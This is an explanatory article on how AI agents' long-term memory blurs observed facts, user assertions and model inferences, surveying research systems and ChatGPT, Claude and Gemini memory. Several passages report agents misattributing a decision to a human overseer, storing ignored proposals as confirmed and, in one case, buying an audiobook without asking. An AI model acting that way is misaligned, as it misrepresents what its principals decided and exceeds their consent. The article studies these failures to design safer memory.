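# Separating observed facts from inferences in the long-term memory of AI agents

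## How agent memory works and how its kinds of statement get mixed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases and code runners. Many agents now keep notes from one session to use in later ones. The notes hold what the agent observed, what it heard from people or read in documents, and what it inferred. These kinds of statement deserve different degrees of trust, but agents often record them together in plain prose, and an agent that reads the notes later may have no way to tell them apart.

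Philip Ward's *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (September 2026) describes a case from his own job, where he runs coding agents that save files for one another in a shared document space. While reading one agent's reasoning as it worked, he saw a line saying, in effect, that "Phil" had decided the job should go a certain way. He had not, and he wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, which could not tell him where the line came from. An earlier agent had written it into a document under his name. Ward says this has happened a few times. He attributes it to models' habit of describing shared work in phrases like "you approved", and he thinks a later agent stops questioning a decision when it is credited to a human. He kept no count and tested neither part of this explanation, and he admits that he cannot know how many such lines he missed.

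*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on something close to Ward's case. The researchers wrote conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down sales pitches without asking first, and the user either accepts or changes the subject. They fed these histories to two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, then inspected what each had stored. The agents recorded 86 to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Because they discarded many proposals, this was roughly 19 to 63% of all ignored proposals, depending on the agent and model. Both models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash, come from their makers' lighter ranges and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates may not carry over to the strongest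 models of late 2026.

### The write, manage and read cycle

A language model works only from what it learned in training and the text in its context window. The surrounding software supplies this text at each step, and it contains instructions, the conversation so far and recent tool results. The window has a fixed size, and its contents are lost when the session ends. To keep information between sessions, an agent needs a memory store, which consists of files or a database. Each item in the store is called an entry.

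Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey published in March, describes the traffic between window and store as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Slightly simplified, the loop has two equations:

*a* = π(*x*, R(*M*, *x*), *g*)

*M*′ = U(*M*, *x*, *a*, *o*, *r*)

Here *x* is the new input, *M* the memory store and *g* the current goal. The reading step, R, searches the store for entries that look relevant to *x*. The model, π, takes the input, the retrieved entries and the goal, and produces an action *a*. Then U writes to the store and tidies it, using the input, the action, feedback *o* from the outside world and any reward signal *r*. The result is a new store, *M*′, for the next step.

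On this account, the model works from R(*M*, *x*), a handful of retrieved sentences. If those sentences don't show where they came from, the model has nothing in its context to judge them by. The two equations also affect each other, because what the agent reads influences its actions, which in turn influence what it writes. Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

The managing part merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes entries. It also turns raw history into shorter, lasting entries, a process known as consolidation. In a harmless example from Du, a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and the store ends up with the entry "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The entry is useful and very likely right, but the user never said it. Routine maintenance can therefore add inferences to a store without anyone asking the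 agent to draw a conclusion. Inferences also enter when new entries are first written. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the raw material for these entries as including tool outputs, but also the model's reasoning, half-finished plans and assessments of its own work. The same process extracts from all of these whatever seems likely to be useful later.

### Observed events, assertions and inferences

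An observed event is something that happened and is in the agent's record, such as a user typing a message or a tool returning a result. An assertion is a claim made by a user, a document, a tool or another agent. An inference is a conclusion the model drew that no source stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) gives an everyday example of an inference. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a short email requesting sick leave, the model can guess at the person's role at work, their relationship with their manager and their health from that request alone.

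An agent that helps a company with purchasing might query a database that lists 14 late orders. The user says that the supplier has moved to Leeds, and the agent concludes that the move caused the delays. The list is a tool result, the user's statement is an assertion, and the agent's conclusion is an inference.

The agent observed a database listing 14 orders as late and a user typing a sentence about Leeds. The log can prove that both events happened, but not that exactly 14 orders are late or that the supplier is in Leeds. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, build a formal scheme on this distinction. Admitting a statement to memory, they argue, records that the agent received it and does not certify what it claims. Similarly, a verified signature establishes who wrote a message, not whether the writer was right. A claim that meets all the system's rules of evidence may still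 be false, and an unsupported claim may be true. The move to Leeds, for example, may well have caused the delays. In their scheme, a user's message can support an entry of the type "attributed report" but not a direct observation of what the message describes, and a guess by the model can never be changed into either type. He and Yu tried the scheme on 24 hand-written cases without a language model, so their work offers a careful specification but no evidence yet about how live agents behave under it.

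The same distinction applies to household robots. In *WorldLines* (2026), Bob tells a robot that the laptop is on the sofa, and the robot's memory stores his report but marks it as less reliable than something the robot saw itself. People's remarks about themselves call for some of the same care. *STALE* (2026), a study of outdated memories, treats a user's message as partial evidence about the user, influenced by their goal and mood at the time, rather than as a direct record of the facts.

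Tool results are often safer than hearsay, but they can mislead too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation, using a search tool that in some runs returned only the first match. Across 36 earlier agents, the agent went ahead in 79% of runs when two records matched and 80% when one did. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, tested in October 2026, went ahead in 93 to 100% of runs with two matches, because nothing in the result indicated a second match. The list of 14 late orders could likewise be only the first page of results. A memory entry that reads "the query returned 14 rows" leaves that possibility open, unlike one that reads "there are 14 late orders".

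In a more encouraging part of the same study, users asked the agent to delete a folder, or do something similar, while the tool reported one item inside. When the user had added "It is empty", the earlier agents that reliably acted on true claims went ahead in only 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user had made no claim. The three newest models never acted on a false claim. Agents can evidently check a claim against a tool result when both are in the context window. But Zhao and colleagues tested single conversations with no memory store. With a store, the claim may come back months later without the tool result that would have contradicted it.

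### How three statements become one

A careful agent could store the purchasing session as three entries:

- The late-orders query returned 14 rows.
- The user said that the supplier had moved to Leeds.
- The agent suspects that the move caused the delays and has not checked.

A model told to be brief may well produce this instead: "The supplier's move to Leeds caused 14 late orders."

The shorter sentence reads well and every word in it has some source, but it leaves out details that would help a reader check it. Someone who doubted the longer version could run the query again, ask the user how they heard about the move, or compare delivery times before and after it. The shorter version also makes a stronger claim. The agent suspected a general link, while the summary gives the move as the cause for all 14 orders. And because the user's assertion has become a noun phrase, "the supplier's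 move to Leeds", a reader who questions the cause will probably still take the move itself for granted. This is a false upgrade, which means storing a claim as better supported, or as permitting more, than its source allows.

Summarising is only one of the places where it can happen. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works published in June, break the life of a stored item into stages, and the late-orders note could go wrong at any of these:

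| Stage | What the system does | What could go wrong with the late-orders note |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Selects which messages and results to keep | It keeps the 14 rows and drops the date range of the query |
| Write | Turns part of the session into an entry | "The user said" disappears from the line about Leeds |
| Validate | Checks the entry before later sessions can use it | Nothing compares the supposed cause with the delivery dates |
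| Organise | Links, merges and summarises entries | Three lines become one |
| Retrieve | Picks entries for a new task | The search finds the conclusion and misses the line that records the doubt |
| Act | Uses the retrieved text | The agent advises dropping the supplier |
| Update | Revises entries in the light of new information | The user corrects the remark about Leeds, and the conclusion drawn from it stays |

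Validation might catch mistakes made in the other stages, but it gets comparatively little attention. Ding and colleagues found 87 works that touch on it, most of them only indirectly, against 269 on retrieval. They also point out that a summary can lose every attribution and still score well on tests of recall, which helps explain why the loss goes unnoticed. Du describes a slower loss, in which each round of summarising drops rare details until only a generic history remains. In his hypothetical example, an instruction never to call the production database directly disappears by about the third round. A single "probably" is an even smaller detail, so it may be lost at least as easily.

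Chen and colleagues measured where errors arise by checking at each step whether an outsider could still recover the user's response to the proposal. The results depended heavily on the software. With one memory system, 46% of the errors arose when information was written to memory; with another, 55% arose when it was retrieved. When the agent had the entire unsummarised conversation in view, 71% of its errors came when it acted, even though the evidence it failed to use was available. A faithful record is therefore necessary, but an agent that has one can still fail to use it.

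In one of their cases of a writing error, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks narrated by the author over ones narrated by a celebrity. The user replied by asking when their passport would expire. The memory system stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks, along with a false example of the user choosing one. Later, all four models tested bought an audiobook based on that entry without asking the user.

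### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists have studied mistakes of this kind in human memory for decades. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for how people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they only thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended this into a framework for judgements about the origin of any memory, including who said something and whether a person saw it or read it.

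The framework's central claim is that memories have no label naming their source. Johnson and Mitchell explain in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* that people work out the source from the memory's characteristics. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds, times and places, while memories of imagined ones include more traces of mental effort. People usually make this judgement quickly, and they get it wrong when the two kinds of memory are alike. A 1973 experiment closely resembles the late-orders case. People heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and often remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had drawn a sensible inference while listening and later mistook it for part of the sentence.

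Agent memory differs from human memory in two ways, one of which favours the agent. Software can attach the label that human memory lacks. It can store provenance, the record of where an entry came from and how the agent derived it, and it can keep an evidence log, the unaltered messages and tool results behind the entry. A person can't replay a past event to check whether the word was "dropped" or "broke". Without such labels, though, the agent is worse off than a person. A stored guess is no less vivid than a stored observation, because a model wrote both in the same even prose, and the agent reading them may be a different model from the one that guessed. Ward's agent had no experience of its own to consult about what Phil had decided. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a version of the human test and found that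 their accuracy depended on how the conversation was laid out.

### A false memory and a false answer

A hallucination is an untrue or unfounded statement that a language model presents as fact. When one appears in an answer, the user sees it and may object, and it leaves the context window when the session closes. A false entry in long-term memory stays out of the user's sight and remains after the session closes. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use the term "memorization hallucinations" for cases in which an agent treats its stored content as reliable without checking it. The model may then reason correctly from a false entry and still reach a wrong conclusion.

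A false memory can start without a hallucination. The user may have been mistaken about Leeds, or the query may have covered only part of the year. "The move probably caused the delays" is reasonable to say to a user who can reply that the delays began months earlier. But if the sentence turns up without "probably" in a later session about renewing the supplier's contract, the query won't be there to check it against, and the reader quite possibly never heard the original remark. Ward notes that the entry remains after the run that wrote it ends. Ding and colleagues add that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

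Chen and colleagues compared the same agents with memory switched on and off. With Qwen3.8-Flash, memory raised the rate at which the agents carried out proposals that the user had ignored by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis. With DeepSeek-Flash, it raised the rate by 6 and 4 points. But memory also made the agents 6 to 24 points less likely to ask needlessly about arrangements the user had accepted.

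## Choosing a memory architecture

Tests by Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of memory software affects where these errors begin. Developers can compare systems by checking what happens to an old entry when new information arrives, and whether the original message or tool result is still available. If a summary drops "the user said" from the remark about Leeds, someone can restore the phrase only if the user's message survives.

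### What five common systems keep and discard

The descriptions below draw mainly on two papers. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compare ten memory systems with their own. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) survey the field and then test eight systems, including one they built. Both teams are describing competitors, and products change between releases, so developers should check the current documentation before relying on the details.

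MemGPT, now developed as Letta, works like an operating system that moves data between fast and slow memory. The model has a small working area in its context window and calls tools to move text to and from larger stores outside it. Past messages accumulate in a raw log, but the model can rewrite the working area at will, and a guess it writes there looks the same as something the user said.

Mem0 makes two model calls for each pair of messages. One picks out facts worth keeping, and the other compares them with similar entries and decides whether to add, update or delete. According to Zhu and Wu, an update replaces the old value and keeps no history. If the user corrects "Leeds" to "Leicester", the store holds only "Leicester". The agent searches the extracted facts and not the conversation, so it can't find anything the extracting model left out.

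LangMem is a set of components for agents built with the LangGraph framework. Sheverev and colleagues single out its ability to rewrite the agent's standing instructions based on experience. The earlier wording and the events that prompted the change are lost unless the developer arranges to keep them.

Zep stores facts as links in a graph of people, places and things, using an engine called Graphiti. Each fact has the date it became true and, where relevant, the date it stopped being true. When new information contradicts a fact, Zep gives the old fact an end date and keeps it, along with a link to the messages it came from. A model infers these dates from the conversation and can get them wrong.

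A-Mem imitates a card index. Each note holds the original text together with keywords, tags and a description written by a model. When a new note arrives, the system links it to similar notes and rewrites their descriptions and tags to reflect it. A note about 14 late orders might therefore gain a description that mentions the supplier's move, although its original text hasn't changed.

| System | What it stores | What an update does to the old entry | Whether the source survives |
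|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT/Letta | Raw messages, plus working text that the model edits | Adds to the log; the model may overwrite its working text | Yes, as a raw log |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted by a model | Overwrites or deletes it | The update loses it |
| LangMem | What the developer configures, including the agent's instructions | Rewrites the instructions | Only if the developer keeps it |
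| Zep/Graphiti | Dated facts in a graph | Marks it as no longer valid and keeps it | Yes, through links to the original messages |
| A-Mem | Notes with original text and a model's description | Rewrites the descriptions and tags of related notes | The original text stays; the earlier description goes |

Zep handles corrections best of the five, but even Zep doesn't store inferences separately from what its sources stated. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes MemGPT, Mem0, Zep and A-Mem for this and offers its own system as a remedy.

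### Hindsight

Hindsight, published in December 2025, is meant to show developers "what the agent knows versus what it believes". It divides the memory store into four parts, which Latimer and colleagues call networks:

- The world network holds facts about the outside world, such as where Alice works.
- The experience network holds what the agent itself did, such as recommending Yosemite to Alice.
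- The opinion network holds the agent's judgements, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.
- The observation network holds summaries of people and things, which a model compiles from the facts about them.

The last name is misleading, because an "observation" in Hindsight is a model's synthesis and may contain several inferences.

Retain, one of three operations on these networks, uses a language model to condense a conversation into two to five narrative facts and give each one a type. The software links facts that involve the same person, are close in time, have similar meanings, or seem to be cause and effect. It also searches for stored opinions that the new facts might affect.

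The recall operation runs up to four searches at once: by meaning, by keyword, through the links and, if the question mentions a time, by date. An entry scores 1/(*k* + its rank) in each list of results where it appears, with *k* set to about 60, and the software adds up the scores. A small model then reorders the leading entries, and the software passes on as many as fit within a set length. All of these steps rank entries by relevance to the question, and the formulas don't account for how well supported an entry is.

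In the reflect operation, the model answers the question using the retrieved entries and a personality profile that sets its scepticism, literalism and empathy on scales from 1 to 5. Another prompt then asks a model to find opinions in the answer, restate them in the first person and give each a confidence score. When later facts arrive, a model decides how each one bears on a related opinion, and the software changes the confidence *c* by a fixed step α:

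- If the fact reinforces the opinion, *c*′ = min(*c* + α, 1).
- If it weakens the opinion, *c*′ = max(*c* − α, 0).
- If it contradicts the opinion, *c*′ = max(*c* − 2α, 0).
- If it is neutral, *c* stays the same.

In one of the paper's examples, the opinion that Python is the best language for data science starts at 0.70, rises to 0.85 and then falls to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15. The score represents how firmly the agent holds the opinion and shouldn't be read as a probability. The rule also doesn't account for whether the reinforcing facts are independent. With a step of 0.15, an opinion that started at 0.5 would reach 1.0 after one person told the same story four times, if the model counted each telling as reinforcement. Personality settings also affect the agent's opinions. In another example, a trusting agent and a sceptical one draw opposite conclusions about remote work from the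 same facts.

The separation between networks depends on the model that extracts the facts. The software requires it to choose one of three labels (world, experience or opinion) but doesn't check that the label fits. No label marks a claim as something a person said. In one sample in the instructions, a user says that their roommate Emily got married and works at Google, and the approved output states both as plain facts without naming the user as the source. The sample is meant to teach the model that "my roommate" and "Emily" are the same person, but it also shows the model what an extracted fact should look like. The user's remark about the supplier would most likely go into the world network as "The supplier has moved to Leeds". Some facts do keep their attribution, such as a sample fact recording that Bob suggested one name for a playlist and Alice preferred another.

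The observation network has a similar weakness. Its prompt forbids opinions and assumptions, yet gives "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good example and "John probably likes his job" as a bad one. A model following these examples could learn to drop the hedge and keep the character judgement. Observations have no confidence scores, so nothing else would mark the judgement as uncertain. The software does at least regenerate an observation when the facts it is based on change.

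Inferences about causes can bypass the opinion network. Latimer and colleagues give the maximum weight of 1.0 to links between facts that the extracting model labels as causal, and the search favours such links. The agent's unchecked hypothesis about the late orders could become a strong link between two "world" facts, with no confidence score.

### Eywa

Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, published in May, keeps the original words and treats everything derived from them as an index that can be repaired or rebuilt. A message passes through these steps:

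1. The software stores the message unaltered, with its speaker, time and session. This is the evidence log.
2. Ordinary code, without a language model, picks out dates, sums of money, version numbers, web addresses and quoted phrases. It also looks for signs of acts such as corrections and rejections. Joshi calls all of these signals.
3. A language model proposes facts based on the evidence.
4. The software checks each proposal against the evidence and the signals.
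5. Proposals that pass become "beliefs", with links to their evidence. The software rejects the others or marks them for repair.

A proposal must pass four checks. Its wording must overlap enough with the source, and any exact values, such as dates and amounts, must match. Its subject must appear in the source or among the people and things already known. It must also preserve any negation or uncertainty that the code detected.

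Eywa therefore uses software to help decide what becomes a belief, which Hindsight does not. In an audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 proposals, or about 8%, mostly because the wording overlapped too little with the source or the model had invented a value. But 67.4% of proposals contained no exact value to compare, so they depended on the looser checks. The number of rejections also doesn't show how many of the 121 accepted proposals claimed more than their sources did.

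Overlapping words are poor evidence that a source supports a conclusion. Suppose the user pastes in the list of 14 late orders and mentions the supplier's move to Leeds. The sentence "The supplier's move to Leeds caused 14 late orders" could well pass all four checks. It uses mostly the same words as the source, names a known subject, has the right number and drops no "probably", because the user never suggested a cause.

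If it did, a person could still follow the link to the user's message and see that nobody had mentioned a cause. This is the main advantage of Eywa's design. Joshi claims only that the links show what a belief is based on, not that the source was right. The answering model usually receives less information than an auditor would. By default it gets the compact beliefs, and the software adds excerpts from the original conversation only for certain kinds of question, such as those asking for a list, a count or an exact detail.

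### Agent Zero Memory

Zhu and Wu make the strongest claim for any of the three designs. They say their system, from August 2026, prevents faulty inferences from corrupting facts by keeping source-locked facts apart from "inferred, revisable experience". It has a timeline of events, a graph linking people and projects to those events, and a "documentary memory" for lasting facts such as the user's profile and preferences. Every item has a date, a pointer to its evidence and a label for its origin, which can mark it as an inference.

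The documentary memory is supposed to be the trustworthy part, but Zhu and Wu give two accounts of how the system builds it. In one, a fixed procedure copies it from notes the user has curated, so it "cannot invent or drift" from what the user wrote. In the other, a language model analyses chats and files and distils them into both the timeline and the documentary memory. Only the copying procedure would keep the model's inferences out. Zhu and Wu built all the stores for their tests from conversation records, which suggests that a model did the distilling.

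Even a perfectly copied assertion can be false. Zhu and Wu class whatever the system reads directly from chats, files and other sources as factual memory, "true unless the source changes". Under that rule, the system treats the supplier as being in Leeds until the user says otherwise. Hindsight's world network also mistakenly treats an accurate record of an assertion as a fact about the world.

The system also lets the model cite only items that it opened while answering. The model must support each claim in its answer with at least one cited item, or decline to answer. Zhu and Wu conclude that fabrication is "structurally excluded".

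Software can easily ensure that a model cites only entries it has opened, but deciding whether an entry supports a claim takes judgement. A model may open an entry, misread it and cite it anyway. The entry may also be wrong. The rule allows a model to cite a stored inference that has no good support, and the pointer from an entry to its evidence may pass through other summaries. The restriction is still useful because reviewers can see which entries to check.

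### What the authors measured

All three teams tested whether an agent using their system answered questions correctly. None tested how often the system stored an inference as a fact, although Joshi's audit of rejected proposals comes close.

Latimer and colleagues tested Hindsight on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, answered 39.0% correctly with the whole history in its context window and 83.6% with Hindsight. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the answers from Hindsight's memories, the score was 91.4%. The researchers set the personality profile to neutral and kept its influence low, because the benchmark tests factual recall and they didn't want strong opinions to form. The test therefore made little use of the network for the agent's own judgements. They also didn't test Hindsight without the separate networks, so better searching could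 account for the entire gain.

Joshi reports 90.19% on LoCoMo, another conversation benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both writing the memories and answering. A side experiment, more useful for choosing an architecture, tested Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model. It scored 69.09% with memories it had written itself and 79.68% with memories written by Sonnet. Joshi presents this as a diagnostic rather than a controlled comparison, but the gap of more than ten points suggests that developers should be wary of saving money on the model that writes the memories.

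Keeping the evidence also helped Joshi find out why answers were wrong. With GPT-4o, Eywa got 59 of the 500 LongMemEval questions wrong. In 12 cases the system had never extracted the fact, in 27 it had failed to retrieve it, and in another 12 it had found the fact but dropped it before the answering model saw it. In only one case, the model had the necessary evidence in its context and failed to use it. Eywa did worst on questions about what the assistant had said, scoring 73.2%, compared with 100% on questions about a user's own statements in a single session. Eywa's evidence log is built around user messages, so its design may be partly responsible, though Joshi doesn't test this.

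Zhu and Wu report the highest scores, with 95.60% on LongMemEval using GPT-5.5 and 93.60% on LoCoMo. Accuracy on LongMemEval ranged from 92.2% to 95.6% across eight models. Removing parts of the search function lowered scores by 1.2 to 1.8 points, but they left the removal of any of the three memories to future work. Their results show that the whole system answers questions well, but do not show whether separating facts from experience contributed.

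The three papers used different models and judges, so their scores can't be used to rank the designs. Sheverev and colleagues made a fairer comparison in July 2026, but they tested memory of research papers, not conversations. They asked 66 questions about 81 papers and limited each system to roughly 30,000 characters of retrieved text per question. A plain search over the original text scored 7.25 out of ten, Mem0 6.97, Hindsight 6.53 and Graphiti's graph 5.27. Their judging method can't distinguish scores less than about one point apart, so the first three effectively tied. Graphiti had come first without the limit, largely because it returned up to 2.6 million characters of raw text per question.

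Plain search over the original text keeps every source intact, and in this test it answered questions at least as well as systems that are much harder to build. A developer who chooses a more elaborate design should have a reason other than better answers, such as being able to audit and correct what the agent has stored.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

People who use consumer assistants can't choose the architecture, so they depend on what the makers document and on the controls provided.

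ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in April 2024, are a list of separate items, and the list has always included some that users did not ask ChatGPT to save. As of October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* defines saved memories as details that users ask ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. In June 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI began to introduce a system that reads past chats in the background and keeps a combined set of memories up to date.

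OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who mentions a coming trip to Singapore. Once the dates have passed, the process rewrites the entry as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This stops the assistant from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But if the user never mentioned the trip again, the system has evidence only that the planned dates have passed, and the user may have cancelled. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would also have kept the entry from going out of date, without recording an inference as a fact.

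In OpenAI's own evaluations, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT stored a guess as a fact.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear under a response that used personal information. OpenAI warns that the summary can leave things out and that the source list may not show everything that shaped the response. Some users would rather have the older list of saved memories, in their own words. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having used that list as "a lightweight configuration layer". An instruction chosen for its exact wording may lose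 its intended meaning when a model paraphrases it. Users can return to the older list where the option is available.

Claude has moved from a single memory summary to separate items. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude used to combine a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours, and still does for some Enterprise customers. It now saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these as short files that the user can read, edit or delete one at a time. By default, Claude leaves out topics such as health, religion and politics.

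Short files are easier to check than a long profile, but a user still has to work out where their contents came from. Claude saves things both on its own and on request, and the help page doesn't describe any label that separates what a user said from what Claude concluded. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same memory, so material from a task can turn up in a later chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that the coding agent Claude Code is not included. Claude can also search the original chats and links to any chat it refers to, so users can compare a remembered topic with what they wrote.

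Google has been more open than its rivals about wrong inferences. On 14 January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. The launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), warned that Gemini might see hundreds of photos taken at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when they actually go there because they love their son. The photos are much better evidence of where the user was than of what they enjoy.

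*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper Google published alongside the launch, lists further errors of this kind. Gemini may take a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets as a sign of the user's taste when the tickets were a present for their brother. It often treats a transaction record as proof that something happened, and so overlooks a returned book or a cancelled booking. Corrections can also fail to last. A user who says they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Google gives no rates for these errors, and the list describes Gemini as it was in January.

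Connecting these apps is optional and off by default. Gemini retrieves information from them to answer particular requests, and Woodward says it will try to explain which information it used. Users can correct a mistake in the chat or ask for a new response without personalisation. But they can do this only if they notice the mistake, and they might find a trip to Australia planned around coffee shops (another of Venkatachary's examples) odd without recognising it as a mistake.

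### Costs that decide the choice

A text evidence log takes up little space, but processing it with a language model costs money. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement of more than 600,000 tokens for Zep to process a single LoCoMo conversation. They call the evaluation independent, but the source they cite is the paper on Mem0, a competing product. Calling a model for every message costs money even if nobody ever asks about most of the history. Even OpenAI had to cut the computing needed for its background process about fivefold before it could offer the new memory to free users.

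Speed depends on how much work the system leaves until someone asks a question. Eywa uses no language model in its search, and it returned results in about 150 to 200 milliseconds from a store of 6,320 facts. Agent Zero Memory uses models to search all three of its stores, and it took a median of 6 to 21 seconds per question and cost between 0.2 and 5 US cents. Its times include writing the answer, which Eywa's do not, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Joshi argues for doing the heavy computation when the system writes an entry, since agents often read their memories far more than they add to them. The drawback is that the model must then choose what to extract before the question is known, though a developer can extract again if the system keeps an evidence log.

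A complete log is also a privacy risk because it preserves everything users said, including remarks about other people who never agreed to have them stored. Memobase, one of the systems in Zhu and Wu's comparison, avoids this by deleting raw messages after processing them. As a result, nobody can trace an entry to its source, and if the model misunderstood a message, the system can't reprocess it.

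Deletion is harder in systems that keep several copies of the same information. To remove something from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any mention in the summary, uploaded files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In Eywa, evidence rows never change, but an operator can delete them for a given user. The search index and the graph are copies of the main database, so they also need updating after a deletion.

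In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat can leave behind the memories that came from it. This is new for Claude, whose older summary dropped material from deleted chats. Users who delete a chat for privacy may therefore delete the evidence for an inference that remains in memory. If they deleted the chat about the late orders, the assistant might still store the inference that the supplier's move caused them, and nobody could check what the user had said.

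An agent that remembers only simple preferences, such as date formats, can use a short list that the user can edit. An agent that advises on dropping suppliers should keep its evidence and link each memory entry to it. If privacy rules require the evidence to expire, the developer has to decide in advance whether the entries drawn from it will expire too or stay with a note that their source has been deleted.

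## Designing the memory record

An agent in the middle of a task may see only a memory entry and not the evidence it links to, so the entry itself must state where it came from, how far to trust it and what the agent may do with it. Developers usually store these details in fields, which are labelled slots that each hold one kind of information, such as a source or a date. An entry together with its fields is a record.

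### Why one confidence score is not enough

The simplest design gives every entry a number between 0 and 1, as Hindsight does for opinions. Suppose an entry about the supplier's move to Leeds has a confidence of 0.5. Any of these could be the reason:

- The user said, "I think they've moved to Leeds."
- The user was certain, but the supplier's website gives an address in Bradford.
- The supplier was definitely in Leeds two years ago, and nobody has mentioned it since.
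- Nobody mentioned a move, and the agent guessed it from a postcode on an invoice.

If an address is stored with only a confidence score of 0.5, the agent can't tell whether the user was unsure of it or it might be out of date. A sensible agent would ask the user how they know the address in the first case and look for a newer one in the second.

*ECoMEM* (October 2026), a design for robot memory, stores a statement's truth, status and confidence in separate fields. The statement can be true, false or unknown, and its status can be tentative, confirmed or stale. A robot can therefore record that a reading was certain when it was taken but is now out of date, whereas a single score would show only mild doubt.

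### Languages that mark the source

Some languages require speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, which linguists call evidentiality. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, a speaker who says that something burned chooses one of four verb endings. The ending shows whether the speaker felt it, worked it out from signs, heard about it from someone else or knows it directly, usually from having seen it.

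English has "apparently" and "I'm told", but a sentence is still grammatical without them, so a model that shortens a note can drop them and the result won't look wrong. A required field works more like the Pomo verb ending, since software can reject an entry that lacks it.

The number of source labels matters too. Turkish speakers say *gitti* for "he went" if they vouch for it and *gitmiş* if they did not witness it, but *gitmiş* covers both hearing that he went and concluding it from his empty chair. A memory store that labels entries only as direct or indirect would give the same label to the user's remark about Leeds and the agent's guess about the delays. The Turkish endings mark the kind of evidence, not its strength, so a speaker may be quite sure of something they inferred.

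### The fields an entry needs

An entry should name whoever made the claim and show whether it quotes them, paraphrases them or goes beyond what they said. Three types of entry (observed event, assertion and inference) are enough for the purchasing agent. The nine types used by He and Yu distinguish between conclusions drawn from stored evidence and knowledge from the model's training. If the source expressed doubt, the entry should preserve the source's hedge and record it separately from any estimate the agent makes.

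Most entries need two dates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (July 2026) distinguishes the time when a fact holds in the world from the time when the system learned it. Suppose the agent posts a contract to a supplier in Bradford on 3 October and learns on 12 October that the supplier has moved. The address was right when the agent used it if the supplier moved on 10 October, but already wrong if the supplier moved in September, though the agent had no way of knowing. With only one date per entry, nobody could later tell which had happened. *Time and Space* (November 2026), a design for personal agents, adds a third date for the event itself, because a supplier that moves on one day may stay at the new address for years.

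Even an accurate entry may not justify an action. He and Yu give each claim a scope, so permission granted for a software task doesn't extend to a financial audit. *DreamBench-SWE* (August 2026), a benchmark for coding agents' memories, can tie entries to particular repositories, files or tasks, and requires a reason for writing each one. An entry without enough provenance goes to review, and the agent can't use it while the provenance check is on. The benchmark's results don't show whether such fields prevent harm, because the rate of harmful memories was zero in every condition.

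An entry should also list the information it is based on. *Space-X* (2026), a system for spatial tasks, links a cropped image to the original picture and each proposed answer to the records behind its claims. But inputs don't always support the conclusion drawn from them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates evidence that supports a conclusion from events that merely influenced it. For instance, a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The agent's suspicion about the delays came from the query result and the user's remark, but neither included a cause. The record therefore needs one field for the inputs the agent used and another for the evidence that supports its conclusion.

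### The late-orders session as three records

With invented dates and log numbers, the purchasing session would look like this:

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The late-orders query returned 14 rows. | The user said that the supplier had moved to Leeds. | The agent suspects that the move caused the delays and has not checked. |
| Type | Observed event | Assertion | Inference |
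| Source | Purchasing database, through the query tool | The user, in chat | The agent, with its model name and version |
| Wording | Count copied by software | Paraphrase of "They've moved to Leeds" | The agent's own |
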